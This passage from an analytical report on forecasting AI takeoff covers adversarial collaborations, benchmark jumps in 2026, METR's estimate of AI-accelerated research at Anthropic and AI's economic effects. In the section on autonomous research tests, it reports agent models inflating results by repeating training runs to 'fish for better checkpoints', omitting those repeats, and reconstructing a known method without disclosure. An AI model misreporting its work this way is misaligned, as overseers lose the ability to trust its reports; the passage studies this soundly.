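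The sceptics' answers imply a gap of at least 350 years between AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work and AI that determines what happens. In Bostrom's terms, the median sceptic expects a very slow takeoff. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, call for more research on this gap.

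Economic growth in the next few years was not a crux. Whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 had no informational value for the median person in either group, partly because it has grown that fast before without AI. For the concerned group, whether growth would reach 15% in some year before 2070 was far more informative than any question about 2030, so the economic evidence that would matter most to them probably won't be available for a long time.

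The groups also started from different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species.

The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these views are. But opponents also fail to converge on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike forecasters arguing about 2100, those scholars could often run a new study together and look at the result.

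### The observations that would move Narayanan

In their April 2025 dialogue, Cotra and Narayanan looked for observations that would distinguish their views, without putting probabilities on them. Cotra suggested most of the observations, and Narayanan said how much each would affect his belief that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress.

| Observation | Why it would count against a speed limit |
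|---|---|
| Skills from games or simulations transfer to open-ended work | AI could skip much of the slow practice in real organisations |
| Developers build a real-world ability mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, or interviewing a client and drafting a legal complaint | Learning wouldn't have to wait for customers |
| An agent can shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell | Narayanan expects costs to fall quickly, so reliability is the obstacle that matters |
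| A general assistant can send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it | Half a dozen separate obstacles would have disappeared within a year or two |
| AI companies let AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money | Businesses would already be trusting AI with broad authority |

Narayanan said the evidence about AI companies would "substantially change" his views on much of what they had discussed. He also suggested a test of fast learning, in which a model becomes fluent in a language it has never seen by studying a phrasebook. Cotra knew of a similar experiment but found it unsatisfying because the model hadn't become fluent.

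The list is more useful than a general promise to keep an open mind, but it has no thresholds. Narayanan didn't say how often an assistant could make mistakes before he would stop using it, or how much authority inside a company counts as broad. Cotra specified 2025 or 2026 for the assistant, so that deadline has nearly passed.

The list is also one-sided, because Cotra said less about what would reassure her. Her worry depends on AI learning new jobs from few examples, so evidence that every job requires its own enormous dataset would weaken it. She said she hoped to live in that world, because problems would appear in smaller forms first and people could learn from them.

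Most of these observations are public, but outsiders can't see how much authority AI has inside AI companies. Cotra fears that companies will use their best AI mainly to speed up research, rather than build an excellent assistant that would be much easier to make later. In that case the outside world could look normal until very late. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he expects AI to learn by being used. They agreed that companies should disclose how they use AI internally, which would help show who is right.

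### The first dangerous use and the last job

Cotra thought that she and Narayanan were partly asking different questions. When he says that change will take decades, he is thinking about how long AI will take to reach everyone, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as heavily regulated hospitals and law firms. She is asking when the first use with explosive consequences will occur, which depends on the fastest adopters.

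In logic, this is the difference between "for all" and "there exists". Suppose a thousand organisations start to rely fully on AI at different times, the first in 2028 and the last in 2075. Two people could agree about all thousand dates, but the one forecasting the last date will expect nearly fifty years of gradual change, while the one forecasting the first will see two years in which to prepare.

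Harmful uses may well come early, because regulations and customers' preferences don't restrain criminals the way they restrain hospitals. Narayanan asked for specific cases. He thought cybersecurity defenders were in a fairly good position, and that the world was badly prepared for pandemics with or without AI.

Cotra then described a hypothetical trial in which AI manages to talk random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would prefer to control the necessary materials, but could accept some form of pause in AI development if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. This is a substantial concession from someone who expects slow change, and it suggests that the two could agree on what to do after a warning while disagreeing about whether one would come in time.

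### Testing worldviews instead of single questions

Forecasters usually write questions with clear yes-or-no answers, so that nobody can argue about the result. Narayanan thinks this makes the questions too narrow. His claim about a speed limit is too vague for a forecasting website, but he says people can still test it by describing two worldviews, collecting many indicators on which they differ, and judging which worldview fits the data better overall.

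The other exercises support him. A single crux closed about 5% of the gap in the institute's study, and the IMO bet depended on which problems the organisers chose. Many weak indicators can add up to strong evidence. If ten independent indicators each give a result that is 1.5 times as likely under one worldview as under the other, the ten results together are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely under that worldview.

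But the indicators may not be independent. If all ten rise because one company releases one excellent model, they may be little more than a single piece of evidence at 1.5 to 1. The method also relies on judgement, and people tend to read ambiguous results in light of what they already believe. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of an AI that resists being shut down, someone who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic will imagine a harmless technicality. Narayanan's approach would therefore work better if each side wrote down beforehand how likely it thought each result was.

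### A workshop that found too little disagreement

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a two-day workshop. The attendees included Sayash Kapoor, *AI 2027* forecaster Thomas Larsen and security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Carlini then wrote a first draft of what the two sides had in common, based on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. The others revised it until they felt it represented their views, and Asterisk published it that November. Besides the agreement about strong AGI, it contains several forecasts:

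- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could match or beat experts on every ability test that the leading companies cited for their 2025 models.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.

Together, the first two forecasts show that neither side put much trust in test scores. Both sides expected AI to do well on tests but sometimes fail badly at simple real tasks. They disagreed about the size of the gap between test performance and useful work, and the *AI 2027* forecasters considered some tests important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research.

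The two sides also agreed on several matters of policy:

- Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow human values and intentions, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never rely on its good behaviour as the only defence.
- Current AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
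- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it helps people learn about AI's weaknesses.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it.

People can act on these policies before they settle the argument about speed. Disclosure would reveal the start of an intelligence explosion if one is coming, and it is also useful if change is slow. The agreement is limited, though, because the *AI 2027* forecasters doubt that people could control a superintelligence and so put much more weight on solving alignment first.

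The statement ended with a plan to develop shared indicators that would show in advance which future was coming. One reader of Asterisk suggested a hard case for these indicators, in which AI does 60% or 70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 but people still supply the important ideas. Automating 70% of the work would make research at most 3.3 times as fast, because people would still do the other 30% at the same speed, and both sides might call that normal. A useful indicator would have to show whether the remaining 30% was shrinking.

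Kapoor and Narayanan's STABL is studying how to measure such progress. The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved away from part of the agreement. They now think that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI has roughly even odds of surpassing top experts before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the statement's "probably not" for strong AGI before 2029.

### Why agreement about the near future settles so little

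Two forecasts can start out almost identical and end up far apart. Suppose one person expects an economy to grow by 3% every year. Another also expects 3% in the first year, but expects the growth rate itself to rise by 30% each year after that, to 3.9%, then 5.1%, and so on. From a starting point of 100, their forecasts after two years are 106.1 and 107.0, a difference that ordinary statistical revisions could hide. After ten years, they are 134 and 323.

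The forecasts may even be identical until some event. For the two sides of the joint statement, the large difference comes after AI can do all of AI research. If neither side expects that within three years, questions about those years won't separate them very well. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same trouble with economic growth.

Some near-term agreement is also only verbal. The *AI 2027* forecasters accepted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, "though only barely", while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon. "Probably not" could mean a 40% chance or a 2% chance. If those were the two forecasts and strong AGI arrived before 2029, the forecaster who said 40% would outscore the one who said 2% by log₂(0.40/0.02), or 4.3 bits, more than four times what was at stake in the IMO bet. If the workshop had asked for percentages, it might have found the near-term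 disagreement it was looking for.

### What each kind of exercise is good for

Surveys of larger groups can show how common each view is, which none of the four exercises could do. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress. One of its surveys described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked respondents to choose among them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that respondents couldn't answer "none of these". Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would have had to choose it anyway, so the number of people who chose it doesn't show how many thought it was too fast.

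| Exercise | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Commits people to numbers before the result | Needs forecasts that differ soon |
| Scored search for cruxes | Shows how much each answer would change each side's forecast | Slow, and sensitive to the wording of questions |
| Dialogue | Turns up observations that neither side had considered | Leaves thresholds and probabilities vague |
| Joint statement | Clears away imagined disagreements and finds shared policies | Lets words like "probably" cover very different forecasts |
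| Expert panel | Shows how common each view is | Depends on the answers it offers |

The exercises have different weaknesses, so one can make up for another. Narayanan's reliable assistant, for instance, came out of a dialogue and isn't defined precisely enough for a bet. If he and Cotra agreed on a list of errands and an acceptable number of mistakes, each could give a probability that an assistant would pass by a certain date. Each could then estimate how much a pass would change their forecast of when AI will transform the economy. If it would hardly change either forecast, they would know to look for a different test before waiting a year for the result.

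## Evidence on whether AI progress is jumping or speeding itself up

In the year after the joint statement, two of the questions dividing the sides became easier to test: whether AI capability has jumped, and whether AI is speeding up AI research. Evidence on the first question comes mostly from benchmarks and mathematics. The best evidence on the second comes from an outside team that spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

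### From under 1% to a perfect score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two November 2026 posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

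A rise from 1% to 79% in eight months looks like a jump, but a jump has to beat an earlier trend, and ARC-AGI-3 was too new to have one. Benchmark scores also tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when ability grows steadily. Suppose a model's odds of success (its successes divided by its failures) grow by the same factor every month. Getting from 1% to 79% in eight months takes a factor of about 2.1, which would produce these scores:

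| March | May | July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 79% |

The odds grow at the same pace throughout, but the score gains three points in the first two months and thirty between July and September.

The real scores rose somewhat more sharply than the steady path. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, new in July, scored 7.8% on the official setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, out by early October, scored 62.7%. The odds rose about twentyfold in roughly three months, compared with ninefold on the steady path. But this is only two models, and the later one could carry notes from one move to the next, which the earlier one may not have been able to do.

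GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on how much the model could remember. The official setup discarded its private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its older moves too. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off. With these changes, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as much output, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

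Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from better setups rather than better models. This only partly supports the continuity view, because changing two settings tripled an existing model's score without any new training. DeepMind's Shah and colleagues worried about this kind of unexpected gain from little effort.

ARC Prize's list also shows a wide gap between strong and weak models. Of its nine ARC-AGI-3 scores for models dated from 7 October to 17 November, four are above 97% and five are below 6%. One of the low scorers, Inkling 2 Small, got 81.7% on the previous version of the test and 2.55% on this one. This gap could mean that a model needs some minimum skill to make any progress. But the four high scores probably come from adapted setups, since Fable 5.2 appears in the list at 97.72%. Scores of 62.7%, 70.3% and 79% on the standard setup show that there were intermediate stages.

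### Seven months ahead on hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Most of these benchmarks measure how well AI can exploit a software flaw it already knows about. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

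Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 result, this one can be compared with an earlier trend, so it can count as a jump in the sense AI Impacts uses. It is small by their standards, because their smallest category starts at ten years. Even so, a company that expected to need its defences in November would have needed them in April.

There was an intermediate stage here too. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic's partners received was much better. The model's size may explain some of the lead, since leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than the company's previous best. If the lead came from extra computing power, progress was still continuous relative to the computing power Anthropic used, and it could slow towards its earlier pace with later models.

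The data on finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, show a misleading spike. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was mostly better at judging how serious they were and raising fewer false alarms.

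### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the best candidate for a real jump in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems. More importantly, AI began solving problems nobody had solved before.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that shared a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, as Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

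Results on some of the most famous problems followed. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper settling that problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that two days later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

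In their 2025 joint statement, the two sides forecast that AI would not independently discover new science before early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, they were wrong by more than two years. Someone could defend the forecast on the grounds that people still chose the problems, or that a proof needs no laboratory. The first defence is weaker, because a mathematician who solves a problem on somebody else's list has still made a discovery. The forecast could still hold for biology or physics. Because both sides signed it, the miss doesn't show that either was right, but it shows that both expected slower progress than AI has made in mathematics.

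Whether this was a jump depends on the measure. In July 2025, the best models could not solve the hardest problem in a contest for school students. AI then went from solving no famous problems to solving several within about a year and a half. But there is no scale of difficulty that runs from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody can say how many years of progress at the old rate this represents. OpenAI's model made some progress on about 9% of the problems it was given, which might mean that steadily improving AI had reached the easier end of the list. That explanation fits the 372 results better than it fits the Riemann hypothesis, unless the problems that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people.

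### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

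METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with a clear definition of success about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one year. The interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

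When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. METR's other explanation was that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the 1.4 figure could be misleading.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but was substantially uncertain. If that share applies to the 1.9 figure, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic had seen "signs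 of life" suggesting that it soon might.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the public report, saying it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, though METR cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions weaken the public support for the 80% figure most, because readers can see roughly where the 1.9 comes from but not why METR attributes so much of it to AI.

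Two other details affect how much to trust the result. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at the same rate as before. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

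A one-time jump in AI progress and a lasting increase in its pace can look the same for a while. Suppose a company makes two years' worth of progress in one year. If half of that came from a single jump, the next year will bring one year's worth of progress, but if the pace has doubled, it will bring two.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work. She now works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

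AI improves through better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only software has sped up, software progress must be 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, because the average of 2.8 and 1 is 1.9.

Software research in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the software speed-up. The table applies this reasoning to METR's different figures, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

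| METR's estimate | Overall progress | Software progress | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, among methods of analysis | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| All developers | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| Highest, among methods of analysis | 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. But the table shows that the result depends heavily on the first column, because squaring turns moderate uncertainty about the pace of progress into very large uncertainty about AI's contribution.

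Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at roughly a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra thought METR's report showed that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

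### Two tests without human help

METR measured what Anthropic's researchers achieved with AI. Two other groups gave AI a research problem and left it to work alone, with much worse results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI. The researchers picked SDPO, a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen SDPO, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

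Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. On a more generous reading it achieved 35%, but the improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described this in its notes as a way to "fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's report didn't mention the repeats. A company that used such agents would have to pay people to check everything the agents produced.

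Owen and Bye then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the difficulty was in carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. But the test covers only one method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

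Narayanan and Kapoor's group ran the second test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to graphics processors and the internet. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

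They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but abandoned them after small, badly designed experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents did far better at the practical work. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer draft. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, and the group's median estimate of the chance that the papers would be good enough to accept was 30%.

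Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When the same conference had two committees judge the same submissions, about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. But the two AI-written papers were not borderline cases, and a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

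### When a computer can check the answer

The three results can all be right, mainly because the tests measured different kinds of work. Timing also explains part of the difference, since METR's data included Anthropic's internal models up to October, while Opus 4.8 was already an older model when Kirgis and colleagues published.

AI does best when a program can check whether it has succeeded. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With 100 attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, it will succeed more than 99% of the time. Without any way to check, the agent has to pick an attempt at random, and its chance is still 5%. With an imperfect judge that approves every correct answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, only about a third of the approved answers will be correct.

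Mathematics is close to the first case. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proofs that a computer can check. Training is similar, because developers can reward a model for correct answers only if they have a way to identify them.

Much of AI research is like this too. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. But an agent can't use such a score to decide which question is worth asking or when to abandon an approach, and those were the decisions that went wrong in their test.

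At Anthropic, people could make those decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes a division of labour in which AI writes code and runs experiments while people set priorities and judge the results. By the bottleneck formula, AI could double a project's speed by doing half the work instantly, even if it couldn't help with the other half.

This explanation has a limit. If Cotra is right that researchers now get ten times as much done, and if they still do the same mix of work, then the work AI can't do can have taken up at most a tenth of their time before. In that case, either AI already helps a good deal with the judging, or judging was never a large part of the job. With the lower speed-ups in the table, the work AI can't do could have taken up a much larger share of their time.

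Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. This may be the most important unknown in the comparison. If most progress comes from improving known scores, the research loop can make a lot of progress before poor judgement limits it.

METR's own measurement has the same bias, because AECI is made of tasks with clear answers. If AI is improving more slowly at other tasks, a doubled rate on AECI exaggerates how much faster AI is becoming useful in general. But AI is also improving at tasks without clear answers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI staff gave six models eleven tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research, and the best model scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial by a colleague,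 AI had failed every task.

The gap might also close if AI became a good enough judge of research to provide the missing score. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as human reviewers, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Developers could train agents against such a judge. But both papers in the test were bad, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

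### Why a doubled rate doesn't show that r is above 1

Progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research only if r is above 1, meaning that software doubles more than once each time the total research ever done doubles. The doubled rate in METR's estimate is compatible with any value of r, so it does not show that this is already happening.

Suppose research effort has been doubling every year and software has been improving steadily. AI then doubles the amount of research once, and effort goes on growing as before. According to the feedback equation, the pace of software progress changes like this:

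| | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace compared with before | 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.14 times | 1.07 times |

The boost fades because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. These figures are the same whether r is 0.5 or 3, because r affects the old pace and the new pace equally.

Research effort would have to quadruple every year, instead of doubling, to keep progress at twice the pace. Whatever r is, AI can supply that growth for a while by taking over more of the work. This source of growth runs out once AI does all the work, and only after that point does continued acceleration depend on r.

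Estimating r would also require knowing how much research went into the year's progress. Suppose software became four times as good, which is two doublings. If the total research ever done also grew fourfold, r would be 1. If it grew tenfold, which is about 3.3 doublings, r would be about 0.6. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Anthropic because it redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress.

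Davidson, whose work with Eth gave the estimates of r, makes a similar distinction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the report strongly shortened his estimate of how long it will take to automate AI research, but made him only moderately more confident of an intelligence explosion afterwards. He divides the loop into three steps:

- Better AI does more research work. He now thinks this step is much stronger than he used to.
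- More research work produces more research overall, despite the limited chips for experiments. He thinks this is stronger too, but that a shortage of chips could still slow things down later.
- More research produces better AI. He thinks this is slightly stronger, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

On the second step, he says the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. The figures above roughly support this. If labour substituted poorly for computing power (an elasticity of 0.5), even unlimited labour could only double research output. METR's main estimate implies that software progress is about 2.8 times as fast, which exceeds that limit, though the estimate for all developers implies 1.8 times, which is within it.

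Davidson thinks the question "still could go either way". He adds that automating AI research would probably make progress two or three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated after that. He doesn't believe the world could cope with that speed either.

### What each position predicts next

If the research-feedback view is right, Anthropic's speed-up will keep growing through 2027 without a matching increase in computing power. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If a similar assessment in late 2027 found AI doing much more of the research but progress still only twice as fast as before 2025, that would be strong evidence that ideas or experiments had become the bottleneck.

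An acceleration could also be a temporary boost. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that the length of the tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, so it was doubling about twice as often. The essay attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. If the current acceleration has the same cause, it should fade even as AI takes on more research.

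People who hold the continuity view expect large surprises only in particular skills, with general ability rising in line with computing power and research effort. In October 2026, public models from different companies had similar scores on Epoch AI's general index. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was as near to the top as any Google model since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This fits Christiano's picture of many competitors better than Yudkowsky's of one project leaping ahead, although the comparison leaves out unreleased models. A new model two years ahead of the trend on the whole index, without a comparable increase in resources, would be strong evidence against the continuity view.

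Kapoor and Narayanan's position implies that AI will keep mastering tasks with checkable answers while improving more slowly at open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If the original researchers keep rejecting the results for the same reasons, the slow-diffusion side will have better grounds for thinking that fully automated research is some way off. If they start accepting the results, the strongest current evidence against an automated AI researcher in 2027 will no longer hold.

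## Evidence on how fast AI capability reaches the wider world

In their 2025 dialogue, Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about what would happen if AI companies greatly accelerated their own research. Narayanan predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual no matter what happened inside the companies. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as before, so that year's economic data provide an early test of his prediction.

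### What AI has added to the economy

Corporate spending on AI is the easiest effect to find. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, more than the cash the five companies' operations bring in.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates how much data centre construction has raised American output. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate the effect of data centre spending above its earlier trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. But Furman assumes that three quarters of it went on imports, which don't count towards American output, so he estimates that GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would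 otherwise have been. Adding the effect of the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

These figures measure demand, so they are weak evidence of whether AI is useful. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever does useful work with it. Furman left productivity out of the calculation and called the signs of an AI effect on productivity "debatable and not large".

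*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a rough estimate Furman gave in July. He put American labour productivity growth at 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and thought AI might have contributed half a percentage point in total over the whole period. He said perhaps a tenth of firms had made marked gains, while most hadn't used AI on a large scale. Others had become less productive for now because they had hired people to work out how to use AI and had seen little benefit yet. Economists call this pattern of losses followed by gains a J-curve.

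Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. AI use is growing quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. In February, Ma (2026) had reported a more optimistic view in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, that the economy was already moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. The later assessments by Furman and the Federal Reserve economists don't rule this out, but they suggest that any productivity gains from AI have been small.

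### How far this is from a slow takeoff

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years, which means growth of about 19% a year. Even if the whole 0.6% had arrived in every country in a single year, it would have raised growth from about 3% to 3.6%.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster but is still tiny compared with the world economy. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. This annualised revenue is less than a two-thousandth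 of world output.

Comparing AI companies' revenue requires care because they may count sales through partners differently. In September, a figure of $70 billion in annualized revenue circulated for OpenAI, but Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that someone had adjusted it upwards to count those sales in full, as Anthropic does.

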